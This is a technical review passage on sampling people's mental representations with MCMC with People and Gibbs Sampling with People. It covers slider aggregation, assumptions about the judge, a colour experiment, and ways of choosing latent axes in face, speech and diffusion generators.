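Sanborn and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer MCMCP to methods in which people sort stimuli into two categories. Suppose the neck lengths of dogs and giraffes, measured from the midpoint between them, have means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. A judge following the ratio rule would label a figure with neck length x a giraffe with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). If the means were −2 and 2 and the variance 2, the formula would be the same. No number of labels can distinguish the two cases, so labels alone can't reveal how long a typical giraffe's neck is, whereas asking people to choose the better of two giraffes can.

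Martin, Griffiths and Sanborn carried out the first direct test on faces in 2012. They asked about happy and sad faces and built the stimuli from eigenfaces, patterns of light and dark computed from a collection of portraits. Mixing the patterns in different amounts produces different faces. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo* reports that the averages of the MCMCP faces represented people's idea of each emotion sooner than averages from reverse correlation did.

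The eigenfaces may have limited what people could express. Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying representations of categories of discrete items using Markov chain Monte Carlo*, ran the same task without a generator, directly on the 1,271 grey portraits behind the eigenfaces. They needed symmetric proposals. Proposing one of the most similar pictures isn't symmetric, because picture A can be among B's nearest neighbours without B being among A's. So they built a network that linked similar pictures and gave each one almost exactly the same number of links. They drew most proposals by walking along these links, but one in ten was a jump to any picture.

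Sixty students took part in groups of ten. Within each group, the chains passed from one person to the next until each had 1,000 trials. Forty other people then rated averages of the chosen pictures from very sad to very happy. The happy averages were rated happier than those from the eigenface experiment, while the sad ones were rated about the same. Hsu and colleagues suggest that this may be because real photographs offer a larger range of faces than eigenfaces do.

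Peterson and colleagues applied MCMCP to neural generators. Their first experiment used DCGAN, an early face generator trained on photographs of Asian faces, with four criteria: male, female, happy and sad. Fifty people each made 64 choices in about five minutes, continuing earlier participants' chains, for a total of 3,200 trials across four chains per criterion. Half of the proposals were small steps, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on each coordinate, and half were large jumps, with a standard deviation of 2. The small steps refine a good face, and the large jumps let the chain leave a region where it is stuck.

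For comparison, the same number of people made the same number of choices between pairs of random faces, as in reverse correlation. Thirty other people then compared the average faces from the two methods and strongly preferred those from MCMCP for all four criteria. The happy MCMCP face had a full smile. The raters still preferred the MCMCP faces after the researchers doubled the number of reverse-correlation trials.

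This comparison was rather unfair to reverse correlation, because a plain average stays bland however many trials there are. An exaggerated template would have been a stronger baseline for MCMCP.

### Classifying real photographs

The second experiment by Peterson and colleagues covered ten categories of objects and scenes. It used BiGAN, a generator trained on 1.2 million small photographs of all kinds. 650 people made 41,600 choices, and each category had four chains of about 1,040 trials each. The coordinates were bounded, so proposals that crossed one bound wrapped around to the other. The proposals had a standard deviation of 0.1 on 60% of trials and 0.7 on the rest.

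The researchers then downloaded about 500 photographs per category from Flickr and tried to classify them using only the human choices. The simplest rule assigned each photograph to the category whose average latent point was nearest. A second rule fitted a probability density to the MCMCP samples and chose the category with the highest density. The table shows the percentage of photographs in each category that each rule classified correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

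| Category | MCMCP, nearest mean | MCMCP, density | Reverse correlation, nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| Body of water | 28 | 31 | 30 |
| Fish | 1 | 18 | 20 |
| Flower | 57 | 44 | 24 |
| Landscape | 67 | 73 | 52 |
| **Average of these five** | **37** | **38** | **30** |
| Bottle | 15 | 25 | 28 |
| Fire hydrant | 11 | 26 | 15 |
| Car | 32 | 56 | 62 |
| Person | 77 | 19 | 12 |
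| Television | 73 | 50 | 13 |
| **Average of these five** | **42** | **35** | **26** |

MCMCP scored higher than reverse correlation on average in both groups, but its nearest-mean rule scored lower in five of the ten categories: body of water, fish, bottle, fire hydrant and car. The rule recognised only 1% of the fish. MCMCP's higher average in the second group comes entirely from people and televisions. A high score in a single category may just mean that the rule gives that answer too often, so the averages are a fairer measure. They are clearly higher for MCMCP, but around 40% accuracy with five options is still low.

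The chains accepted about half of all proposals, which Peterson and colleagues consider close to the usual goal. But under Barker's rule, a converged chain accepts at most 50% of proposals on average, and it reaches 50% only if the judge is indifferent between every pair and so chooses at random. Unless the chains were still moving towards better regions, or people were biased towards the new picture, many choices must therefore have been close to random. Perhaps the small steps produced pictures that were too alike to choose between, and the large ones produced pairs in which neither picture resembled the category.

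The choices classified photographs above chance, so they were not entirely random. This result is stronger evidence than the plots in the same paper, where the MCMCP samples for different categories form separate clusters and the reverse-correlation samples do not. Successive points in a chain resemble one another, so even chains of random choices form clusters, and the researchers plotted the samples on a plane calculated to separate the categories. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee the chains explored enough of the space to capture the concepts fully.

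### Single bits and small steps

A choice between two stimuli provides at most one bit of information. Giraffes took up about one part in 25,000 of the stick-figure space, so even a perfect series of yes-or-no questions would need 15 answers to find them. The choices in MCMCP are far from perfect questions because it proposes changes at random. In the animal study, burn-in alone took roughly 160 choices per chain. GSP replaces the choice with a slider partly to get more information from each trial.

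The width of the proposals is a trade-off. Small random steps partly cancel out, so if each one covers a tenth of the concept's width, crossing it takes around 100 accepted steps, or 400 trials if the judge accepts a quarter of them. Large jumps usually land on poor examples of the concept, and this gets worse with every added dimension. If a jump had an even chance of landing on an acceptable value in each of nine independent dimensions, it would succeed in all nine once in 512 tries. Sanborn and colleagues aimed for an acceptance rate of 20 to 40%, a rule of thumb from ordinary computer sampling, and chose the width by testing it on people first.

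Concepts with several separate peaks are harder still to sample. In another experiment, Sanborn and colleagues had people search for apples, oranges and grapes among coloured shapes. Red apples and green apples may be two peaks with a region of unconvincing brownish apples between them. To help the chains cross such regions, the computer replaced the whole shape in a tenth of the proposals and the whole colour in another tenth. The chains still did not mix well. The researchers suggest tempering, in which some chains run with a lower γ, cross the gaps more easily and occasionally swap places with the others. They think instructions or rewards might change a person's γ, but they did not test this.

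People may also favour one of the two stimuli for reasons unrelated to the criterion. If a judge sometimes keeps the current stimulus out of habit, moves in both directions become rarer by the same factor, so the chain slows down but its stationary distribution stays the same. A preference for new stimuli does more harm. When Sanborn and colleagues simulated a judge who automatically took the new stimulus half the time, the peaks stayed roughly in place but the map became too wide. Mixing trials from several chains and categories makes people less likely to grow attached to a stimulus or tired of it.

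Blundell, Sanborn and Griffiths (2012), in *Look-Ahead Monte Carlo with People*, tried to make the steps less aimless by letting people choose a direction first. Participants had to find rectangles whose height was 1.618 times their width. On half the trials, they watched four short animations, each showing how the rectangle would change in one direction, and picked the one that looked right for longest. On the other half, they made an ordinary choice between the current rectangle and one further along that direction.

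With ten chains of 100 trials for each method, the median error in the estimated ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.52, and the acceptance rate for rectangles rose from 38% to 46%. But successive rectangles were more alike, and a look-ahead chain contained only as much information as 5 independent samples, compared with 11 for plain MCMCP. It is also unclear how much people used the animations. They switched to a new direction 75% of the time, exactly the rate expected from random picking, since three of the four animations were new. The mathematics of MCMCP extends to choices among several stimuli, but people's choices seem to follow the ratio rule less well when there are more than two.

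### Letting a network make the proposals

Another remedy is to guide the proposals with a neural network that has already learned something about the concept. In the 2023 conference talk *Exploring human representations of facial affect by integrating a deep generative model*, Yan, Chater and Sanborn used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each face into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the face from it. The VAE gave the chain fewer numbers to search and steered the proposals towards faces it associated with the category. They report that the chains reached an individual's idea of a happy or sad face in a single session of fewer than 150 trials. Earlier MCMCP experiments on facial emotion needed thousands of choices, with chains passed from person to person, so their maps described groups rather than individuals.

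Yan, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Recovering individual mental representations of facial affect*, later compared VAE-guided chains directly with unguided ones. They found that most guided chains converged within one session, faster than unguided ones, but describe these results as preliminary.

Guidance changes what the chain samples, however. Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026), in *PriorProbe*, work this out for a version in which a network called the gatekeeper proposes each new face without regard to the current one. The proposals are no longer symmetric, and the stationary distribution becomes

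π(z) ∝ p(z|C) G(z),

where G(z) is the probability that the gatekeeper proposes z. If a person finds two faces equally sad but the gatekeeper proposes the first four times as often, the chain will visit the first four times as often. With a judge who tossed coins, the chain would simply reproduce the gatekeeper's idea of sadness, and several such chains would agree with one another almost immediately. Fast convergence is therefore weak evidence that a guided chain has found the person's own concept.

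Weighting each sample by 1/G cancels the gatekeeper's influence. Yan and colleagues use this correction to estimate how strongly each person expects each emotion before seeing a face. They built a face generator that represents expression with 16 numbers, separately from identity, and used an existing emotion-recognition network as the gatekeeper. Participants alternate between picking the face that better fits an emotion and picking the emotion that better fits the chosen face. The researchers weight the resulting emotions and combine them with the network's predictions. The combination predicted each participant's labels for ambiguous faces better than the network alone did, and it predicted their labels for clear faces equally well.

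Because of the weights, an answer that the gatekeeper gave a 1% chance counts fifty times as much as one it gave a 50% chance, so a few accidental answers can distort the estimate. If the gatekeeper never proposes a certain kind of face, no weighting can recover it. Both problems are worst for people whose idea of an emotion differs most from the one the network learned, and an individual map would be most informative for these same people.

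## Gibbs Sampling with People, or adjusting one dimension at a time

GSP gives the judge a slider instead of a pair of stimuli. The slider controls one latent dimension while the others stay fixed, and the judge moves it until the stimulus fits the criterion as well as possible. Harrison and colleagues designed the method to reach good examples of a concept in fewer trials than MCMCP, and without tuning a proposal width.

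### The algorithm

Suppose the criterion is "lavender" and the latent space is colour, with dimensions for hue, saturation and lightness.

1. The computer picks a random starting point, such as hue 100, saturation 40 and lightness 20, which is a dark green.
2. It connects hue to the slider. The judge watches the colour change and stops at the best match for "lavender", perhaps hue 270. The colour is now a dark purple.
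3. The computer keeps that hue and connects saturation to the slider.
4. After saturation comes lightness, and then the cycle starts again with hue.

One pass through all the dimensions is a sweep. Later sweeps are necessary because the best setting for one slider can depend on the others. A judge might prefer a bluer hue once the colour is pale. The computer records the point after every step, and the points recorded after burn-in make up the map. Harrison and colleagues also randomised which end of the slider stood for high values on each trial, so that a judge's habit of stopping on the left would not always push the chain the same way.

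A slider can have as few as two positions. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), 272 people coloured four-by-four boards of red and blue tiles. On each trial, one tile was hidden, and the participant clicked the colour that would let a very simple rule describe the board. The next participant got the same board with another tile hidden. The 100 chains ran for 15 sweeps each, or 24,000 clicks.

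### Why slider settings are samples

Under the same noisy-utility account that justifies MCMCP, the judge stops at position i with probability

P(i) = exp(γℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(γℓ_j),

where ℓ_i is the utility of the stimulus at position i and the sum runs over every position on the slider. This formula is called the softmax. With only two positions, it becomes Barker's rule. The table shows how often a judge would stop at each of three positions.

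| Utility of the position | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 33% | 24% | 5% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 95% |

To see why such choices sample from π(z) ∝ exp(γℓ(z)), suppose that a chain already follows π and that the next slider controls dimension k. Write z_k for that dimension and z_−k for all the others. The slider leaves z_−k alone, so those coordinates still follow π(z_−k). The judge then sets z_k with probability

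exp(γℓ(z_k, z_−k)) / Σ_j exp(γℓ(z_k^j, z_−k)) = π(z_k | z_−k),

because the unknown constant in π appears above and below the line and cancels. The new point therefore has probability π(z_−k) π(z_k | z_−k), which is π(z) again. No step disturbs π, so it is the chain's stationary distribution. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, and in GSP people make the random draws.

A chain that starts elsewhere moves towards π. Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, describe each step as replacing one conditional distribution and leaving the rest unchanged. Such a step can never take the chain further from π, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The chain must also be able to reach every point. According to *Operations for Learning with Graphical Models*,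 it can if no combination of settings has probability zero. GSP meets this condition in theory because exp(γℓ) is always positive, although a chain may take a very long time to cross a region of tiny probability.

Cherep and colleagues point out that this kind of method needs the choice rule to hold only for stimuli that differ in one dimension. This is a weaker requirement than in MCMCP, where the two stimuli can differ in every dimension.

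But γ has to be the same for every slider. Suppose a judge wants two tiles to have the same colour, with utility 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and has a γ of 1 for the left tile and 3 for the right. The tiles will match 73% of the time after the judge sets the left tile and 95% after the judge sets the right one, so the chain has no single stationary distribution. Takabatake and Akaho show that a chain with such inconsistent choices and a fixed order of dimensions cycles through several distributions. The recorded samples converge to the average of these distributions, which here gives a match 84% of the time. If the inconsistencies are small, the average stays close to the intended distribution. Real judges may well be sharper about hue than about saturation, so a GSP map is probably an average of this kind.

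### How much information a slider provides

An MCMCP choice provides at most one bit of information, whereas a slider with 25 positions could provide up to 4.6 bits, and one with 360 positions up to 8.5, although noise keeps real answers below these limits. If judges can reliably find the best tenth of a slider, each answer provides about 3.3 bits, more than three perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could. A judge can also move from one end of a dimension to the other in a single trial, while an MCMCP chain can do so only when a suitable proposal comes up. Harrison and colleagues also suggest that people may find stimuli easier to compare when they differ in only one respect.

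To provide this extra information, the judge has to go through many stimuli in each trial, and the computer has to generate them all. In a study of emotional speech by the same researchers, every slider needed 25 synthesized recordings, while an MCMCP trial needs only one new stimulus. This demand was too high when Cherep and colleagues tried sliders with AI judges, because the models moved back and forth or took tiny steps, and every move required another image. They write that this "complicates the purported GSP information advantage". They switched to a hybrid, in which the judge chooses between the current image and one that differs in a single dimension.

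Cherep and colleagues also rejected ordinary MCMCP, because proposals that change d dimensions at once must shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so the number of trials needed grows in proportion to d. A sweep that changes one dimension at a time also takes d trials, so any saving has to come from larger moves and easier comparisons.

### Combining several answers

A single answer can be poor even with a slider. In the table above, a judge with a γ of 1 misses the best position a third of the time. Researchers can reduce this noise by aggregation, showing the same slider to several people and passing on their combined answer.

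If utility has a single peak and falls off quadratically on both sides, the answers form a bell curve with a variance proportional to 1/γ. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, so the chain behaves exactly as if γ were n times larger. With ten answers per step, the map peaks in the same place but is 32% as wide.

As the number of answers grows, the noise disappears and the chain always moves to the best position on the current slider. The method becomes coordinate ascent, an optimisation method that quickly finds a good example of the concept but, like MCMCP with a perfectly consistent judge, does not measure its spread and can get stuck. Suppose a judge gives two red tiles a utility of 2, two blue tiles 1 and a mixed pair 0. To get from blue to red, the chain has to pass through a mixed pair. A judge who sees two blue tiles turns one of them red 27% of the time with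 a γ of 1, but only about once in 22,000 trials with a γ of 10.

Researchers disagree about what GSP is for. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, write that MCMCP and GSP aim to obtain samples that represent the whole distribution, which takes many trials. Van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues (2024), in *Giving Robots a Voice*, describe GSP as an efficient way to optimise a stimulus. They used it to find voices for 175 pictures of robots, with eight sliders and five people per step. Each chain had 15 or 16 steps, so people adjusted each slider about twice. That may be enough to find one suitable voice for a robot, but it is far too few steps to map all the voices that would suit it.

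Aggregation is also useful when stimuli are slow to make, because several people can use the same slider while the computer prepares the next one. But it multiplies the number of trials. One conference reviewer of Harrison and colleagues' paper asked whether ten answers per step would cancel the gain per answer. Another worried that aggregated samples looked much more alike and might hide the shape of the distribution.

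The mean can also be a value that nobody chose. Suppose ten people adjust the hue for "apple", and five stop at red (0) and five at green (120). Their mean is 60, which is yellow. Hue is also circular, so 350 and 10 are both close to red, but their ordinary mean is 180, which is cyan. Harrison and colleagues therefore used a circular mean for hue, which gives red for 350 and 10 but still gives yellow for the apples.

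One alternative is to smooth the answers into a density curve and pass on its highest point, which would be red or green, but the curve is unreliable when there are few answers. Harrison and colleagues tried this with five answers per step in a study of faces, and it worked no better than the mean, apparently because most sets of answers had only one peak. Van Rijn and colleagues passed on the median to avoid "an unpopular intermediate value". The median of five answers is always one that somebody gave, but it can still be unpopular. If two people choose red, two choose green and one chooses yellow, the median is yellow. For a slider that selected one of eight sound effects, where a middle value has no meaning, van Rijn and colleagues used a majority vote.

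### One person or many

In a within-participant chain, one person makes every adjustment, so the samples reflect that person's concept. In an across-participant chain, a new person makes each adjustment, so the samples reflect what the group shares.

Across-participant chains are harder to run. Whenever a participant was ready, Harrison and colleagues' software had to find an unfinished chain that the participant had not yet joined and nobody else was working on. If a participant took longer than 60 seconds, the software cancelled the trial so that others could continue the chain. Researchers can discard a within-participant chain if the person leaves halfway. When someone left an across-participant experiment early, Harrison and colleagues kept that person's answers because other participants had already built on them.

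The advantage is that each participant has little to do. *Using Gibbs Sampling with People to characterize perceptual and aesthetic evaluations* (Van Geert and Jacoby, 2024) studied patterns that varied in colour, shape and size. With at most 50 trials each, 98 people completed 200 chains of 24 steps, 50 chains for each of four criteria, such as "pleasant". The study did not aggregate answers. To test whether the maps were stable, it compared maps from different halves of the data. Average reliability was between 0.79 and 0.90, depending on the criterion. In a second experiment with six dimensions and chains twice as long, the reliability estimates were less certain, and some of the plausible ranges extended below 0.70.

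A reliable group map may still describe nobody in the group. Suppose half the participants trust young, smiling faces and the other half old, serious ones, and each person sets the available slider to their own ideal, whatever the rest of the face looks like. If they arrive in random order, a quarter of the samples will be young and serious and another quarter old and smiling, although nobody trusts either kind. Running each chain with a single participant would keep the two ideals separate. Harrison and colleagues treat differences between people as part of the noise in utility, but a reviewer of their paper thought it unlikely that people share a single distribution for a concept like "attractive".

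Researchers could also give one person all the sliders at once, an older technique called the multidimensional method of adjustment. Harrison and colleagues argue that GSP has two advantages over this technique: a model that connects slider movements to utility, and a principled way to divide the task between people. Adjusting one slider at a time is also easier. In *GANSlider* (2022), 138 people tried to reproduce target images by adjusting several sliders of an image generator, and a pilot study had shown that tasks with many sliders can be very challenging.

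### Assumptions about the judge

The softmax formula assumes that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution and is independent from one slider position to the next. Harrison and colleagues expect the exact shape of the noise to matter little, as in MCMCP, but independence is more doubtful. Neighbouring positions look almost the same, so whatever makes a judge overrate one of them probably affects the next one too. They say this could have a subtle effect and suggest that later models include this dependence. The effect can be large in an extreme case. Suppose a slider has eleven positions of equal utility, ten of which look identical while the eleventh looks different. Under the formula, the judge stops among the ten 91% of the time, but a judge who treats the ten as a single option would stop there only 50% of the time. The map would then give too little weight to wide regions in which the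 stimulus hardly changes.

The derivation also assumes that the judge inspects every slider position. If the judge skips some, the sum in the formula covers only the positions visited, as if the slider were coarser. Harrison and colleagues expect this to do little harm, because people concentrate on the promising part of the slider and can guess what lies between positions they have tried. However, Harrison and colleagues did not test how skipping affects a map, and a judge who settles for the first acceptable position could miss a better one at the far end. An experimenter can require some exploration before accepting an answer, but requiring people to try every position is often impractical.

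The last assumption is that earlier trials don't affect the current one. It is most likely to fail in a within-participant chain, where one person sees many similar stimuli in a row. Across-participant chains mostly avoid the problem, because nobody returns to the same chain. Harrison and colleagues ran their speech experiment both ways and found no material difference, which suggests that memory had little effect there. Their within-participant chains had only 21 steps, so memory might still affect much longer ones.

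### The colour experiment

Harrison and colleagues compared GSP with MCMCP in a simple colour space, since a method that fails on colours is unlikely to succeed on faces. The dimensions were hue (0 to 360), saturation (0 to 100) and lightness (0 to 100). They used eight words: chocolate, cloud, eggshell, grass, lavender, lemon, strawberry and sunset. For each word and method, they ran five across-participant chains of 30 steps from random starting colours.

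The first version used MCMCP, with Gaussian proposals with a standard deviation of 30. The second used GSP with one answer per step, and the third used GSP with the mean of ten answers per step. Altogether, 422 people took part after passing tests of colour vision and vocabulary. The first two versions needed 1,200 trials each, and the third needed 12,000.

Another 322 people then rated how well the colour from each step matched its word, on a scale from 1 to 4. Each colour received about five ratings. GSP's ratings rose faster than MCMCP's and reached a higher level. Many MCMCP colours had little to do with their word. GSP produced far fewer such colours, and the version with ten answers produced fewer still. The researchers then checked several other explanations for the difference.

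| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slider trials take longer | Compare ratings for equal amounts of participants' time | GSP with single answers still clearly beat MCMCP |
| The proposals had the wrong width | Repeat MCMCP with standard deviations of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 | Narrow proposals often never reached the right colour, and wide ones could not refine it |
| The question did not suit MCMCP | Ask about the likeliest, best-matching or most typical colour | No visible effect |
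| Only GSP had aggregation | Collect ten answers for each MCMCP choice | Ratings improved only a little |
| Researchers usually average MCMCP samples | Average all the colours from step 7 onwards | The averages for chocolate, eggshell and lavender were still wrong |
| MCMCP explores more widely | Compare the hues with ratings of 4,000 random colours | MCMCP had false peaks, such as red for grass and blue for lemon |

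The time comparison also partly answers the reviewer's question about ten answers per step. For the same participant time, single answers seemed to do better during the first few steps, because a noisy chain quickly leaves a bad starting colour, but aggregated GSP later overtook them. Aggregation helped MCMCP much less because ten people choosing between two colours still produce only one binary decision.

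The checks on the proposal widths, the wording and the averages are weaker than the others, because the researchers looked at the colours instead of collecting ratings. They also used the same proposal width on all three scales, although a standard deviation of 30 is 30% of the range of lightness but only 8% of the range of hue. A random starting colour is on average 90 degrees of hue from its target, or three standard deviations, and a random walk needs about nine accepted moves to cover that distance. While the judge finds all the hues equally wrong and accepts half the proposals, nine moves take about 18 trials, more than half of the chain.

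The false peaks may therefore be left over from the random starting colours, since the researchers discarded only the first six steps. The colour experiment is good evidence that GSP finds suitable colours sooner than MCMCP, but it can't show where the MCMCP chains would have ended up if they had been longer or had used a separate width for each scale.

The comparison with MCMCP also changed two things, because GSP uses a slider and varies one dimension at a time. A version of MCMCP that changed only one of hue, saturation or lightness in each proposal, like the hybrid that Cherep and colleagues later used, would have shown how much of the gain came from each difference.

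### Why the axes matter

Harrison and colleagues conclude only that GSP is better "when the stimulus space is well-parameterized", and their colour space suited it well. They chose hue, saturation and lightness because these are closer to how people see relations between colours than the red, green and blue values that screens use. A judge can make a colour lighter by moving one slider, whereas with red, green and blue sliders they would usually have to move all three, and moving only the red one would also change the hue.

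How much this can slow a chain depends on the shape of the concept. Suppose the good examples form a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud four times as long as it is wide. If one slider runs along the cloud and the other across it, every sweep gives a new independent sample. If the sliders are at 45 degrees to the cloud, a good setting for one depends heavily on the other, and each move covers only a short stretch of the cloud's length. The chain then needs about eight sweeps to provide as much information as one independent sample, or about 50 if the cloud is ten times as long as it is wide. MCMCP would do equally well with either pair of axes if its proposals were equally wide in every direction, so GSP could lose its advantage.

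The same problem occurs in ordinary computer sampling. In a simulation for *Network Modeling of Asynchronous Change-Points in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), a Gibbs sampler that updated one variable at a time stayed in the same state for long periods. It needed 58.5 draws to give as much information as one independent draw, while a method that updated many variables together needed 1.2.

Sliders can also fail because they hardly change the stimulus. Harrison and colleagues tested this with a face generator whose directions were ranked by how much the faces varied along them. When they replaced the top ten directions with the 71st to 80th, the chains performed poorly because those directions make almost no visible difference to a face.

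## Choosing the latent dimensions that people adjust

StyleGAN's own coordinates make poor sliders. There are 512 of them, so one sweep of GSP would take 512 steps, and the 50-step chains that Harrison and colleagues ran on faces would have covered less than a tenth of them. Most of the sliders would also have a faint or muddled effect, because the input coordinates are no more meaningful than random directions. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) moved faces, cars and cats along random directions, and each direction changed some mixture of pose and appearance. They also found that varying eight random directions in StyleGAN2, an improved version of the generator, hardly changed a picture of a cat, while fixing those eight and varying the other 504 changed almost everything. On average, eight random directions out of 512 account for only 1.6% of the variation.

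Researchers therefore build a short list of new axes, and the judge adjusts only those.

### Principal components of a face generator

Härkönen and colleagues find their axes with principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no labels and no human judgements.

1. The computer draws a million random inputs z and converts each into w, the second set of 512 numbers that StyleGAN computes from its input.
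2. PCA finds the direction along which the w points spread most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on through all 512.
3. To edit a face, the computer adds multiples of these directions to its code: w′ = w + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, where each v is a direction and each x can be a slider.

PCA would be useless on z, because z varies equally in every direction. StyleGAN's network converts z to w, which varies more in some directions than in others, and PCA ranks those directions by variance. In StyleGAN2's face model, the first 100 components account for 85% of the variance, the first 200 for 92.5% and the first 400 for 98.5%. Faces rebuilt from the first 100 look almost the same as the originals. In every model that Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes of viewpoint and layout were confined to roughly the first 20 components.

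A high-ranking component may still mix attributes, since PCA ranks components only by how much variation they capture. The second component for faces turns the head and also changes the person's apparent gender. StyleGAN feeds w into each of its layers separately, and applying this component to the first three layers alone gives a purer rotation. Other mixtures probably come from the training pictures. For example, making a car sportier tends to put it on an open road, as in an advertisement. A slider's effect can also depend on the starting face. The "wrinkles" direction ages adults but does almost nothing to a child.

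Harrison and colleagues kept the top ten of 512 components and let each vary by up to two standard deviations from its mean. To make the sliders respond quickly, their software rendered each slider's range as a short video beforehand, and the slider's position selected the frame.

### Style weights in a speech model

Some speech synthesizers already contain a short list of controls, called style tokens. During training, one network compresses the speaking style of a recording, such as its rhythm and pitch, into a vector. The system compares this vector with a small bank of learned vectors, the tokens, and gives each token a weight. The synthesizer receives the weighted sum of the tokens together with the text, and training adjusts the whole system so that the output matches the recording. Training uses no style labels, so the tokens represent whatever variation helps to reproduce the recordings.

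After training, a researcher can set the weights directly instead of using a recording, so each weight can serve as a slider. Studies of emotional speech have used GSP in this way. The method discards any variation in speaking style that a mixture of the tokens can't express. The weights usually have to add up to one during training, so raising one lowers the others, but GSP requires every other dimension to stay fixed. The researcher can drop the requirement that the weights add up to one, but some combinations will then be unlike any the synthesizer was trained on.

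In their study of emotional speech, Harrison and colleagues defined seven dimensions by hand, including duration, pitch level and pitch range. Such dimensions have clear meanings from the start, but they cover only the changes the researchers thought of. Harrison and colleagues suggest adding spectral features, which affect the timbre of a voice.

### Trained sliders for diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from a large grid of random noise and has no compact code like StyleGAN's w. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses the images that the model produces.

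1. The user supplies a prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and the model generates about 5,000 images from different random noise.
2. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. PCA finds the main directions in which the embeddings vary.
4. For each direction v, the computer trains an adapter, a small addition to the diffusion model's weights that should push images along v.

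The training minimizes 1 − cos(Δφ, v), where Δφ is the change in an image's embedding when the adapter is switched on. This loss is zero when the change points in the direction of v. It doesn't depend on the length of the change, so one unit on one slider may be much more visible than one unit on another. The adapters are small because each changes a weight matrix only by the product of a column and a row of numbers. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix therefore needs 2,000 new numbers instead of a million. Training 64 sliders takes less than two hours on a single graphics processor.

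The sliders leave out the weaker directions and anything CLIP doesn't capture. Gandikota and colleagues warn that this may include culturally specific concepts. Other networks can replace CLIP. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, gave finer control over facial features, and some of the resulting "person" sliders also worked on dogs.

To test how much variation the sliders cover, the researchers trained 64 of them on art and generated pictures with three random sliders active at a time. They compared these with pictures prompted with real artists' names, taken from a list of 4,388 that enthusiasts had compiled by hand. People judged the slider pictures more diverse in 54% of comparisons, so the two sets were about equally diverse. Adding sliders improved coverage, but the gains became small after about 40. This is good evidence that the sliders produce variety, but a concept may depend on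 an attribute that contributes little to variety.

Sparse autoencoders are a newer source of axes. A sparse autoencoder converts the activity inside a generator into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one image, and learns to reconstruct the original activity from that list. If a feature corresponds to something recognizable, increasing it during generation should add that thing to the picture. Cherep and colleagues say sparse autoencoders are compatible with their sampling method, but they used SliderSpace. Because the list of features is long, someone would still have to choose a few for the sliders.

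### Labels for automatic axes

PCA ranks axes but doesn't name them. For each of four kinds of image, Cherep and colleagues trained 64 SliderSpace axes and hand-picked ten that had recognizable effects and seemed useful for their questions. They then labelled these ten automatically. For faces, they scored 261 candidate descriptions by how much better each one fitted the images at the high end of a slider than those at the low end. A language model then wrote a final label based on the leading candidates, and had to give each slider a different one.

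| Final label | Leading candidates, in the order listed |
|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Eyeglasses, full beard, long beard, trimmed beard, stubble |
| Smiling | Smiling, East Asian, Southeast Asian, grinning, smirking |
| Child | Child, East Asian, unnatural hair colour, dreadlocks, dyed hair |
| Feminine | Earrings, female presenting, feminine, no makeup, ponytail |
| Earrings | Female presenting, feminine, earrings, Southeast Asian, Pacific Islander |

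The last two labels could almost be swapped. The "eyeglasses" slider also seems to add facial hair, so a judge who raises it for some criterion may be responding to beards. The scores come from another embedding network and may contain errors, but they are a reason to look at the images before interpreting a map by its labels.

### Does the choice of axes matter?

Harrison and colleagues tested several sets of axes on the same face generator. Besides ordinary PCA, they tried sparse PCA, which builds each axis from only some of the 512 numbers in w, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes whose values are statistically independent. With each set, they ran 30-step chains for "attractive" from the same starting faces and asked other people to rate the results. Ordinary PCA did slightly better early on, but the difference seemed to disappear later. Only the faint 71st to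 80th principal components clearly did worse.

This comparison covers a single adjective, and the three successful sets may have been very similar. ICA programs commonly reduce the data with PCA first, in which case the ten ICA axes would span the same ten-dimensional subspace as the PCA axes, but in different directions. Härkönen and colleagues found that the principal components of StyleGAN2 were already nearly independent and roughly Gaussian, so there may also have been little basis for ICA to favour one rotation of the axes over another.

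The result for the later components may depend partly on the sliders' range. Härkönen and colleagues report that the first ten or so components give realistic pictures only within about two standard deviations, whereas a later one that controls the roundness of the face works up to 20 standard deviations. If Harrison and colleagues kept the limit of two for the 71st to 80th components, those sliders were unlikely to produce a visible change.

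Ratings also can't show whether the axes leave something out, since they may contain very attractive faces of only one kind. Cherep and colleagues checked for such gaps by running one chain of 1,000 trials for each of ten descriptions of people, such as "woman", "black person" and "elderly person", with one AI model as the judge. A second AI model then decided whether the leading images matched the description. All of them matched for eight descriptions, but only 20% matched for "hispanic person" and none for "elderly person".

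The missing faces are surprising because the prompts used to train the sliders described elderly men and women from eight ethnic groups, and Hispanic people of four different ages. Cherep and colleagues think the image model could still produce such faces but that ten sliders may be too few to steer it to them. A single chain could also have missed a region that the sliders can reach. The successes call for some caution too, because a chain for "young person" might succeed without much searching if most slider settings produce young faces. If the sliders can't produce elderly faces, the absence of those faces from a map of "trustworthy" isn't evidence about whether the judge trusts old people.

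### Directions named by people

Automatic methods rank axes by variation in a network, which may not match the changes people notice. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, started from people's descriptions instead. They used BigGAN, a generator that can draw many kinds of scene, and adjusted 1,280 random directions so that each changed a chosen layer of the network as little as possible, which kept much of the picture the same. They applied every direction to pictures of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and an outdoor market, and asked online workers to describe how each picture changed.

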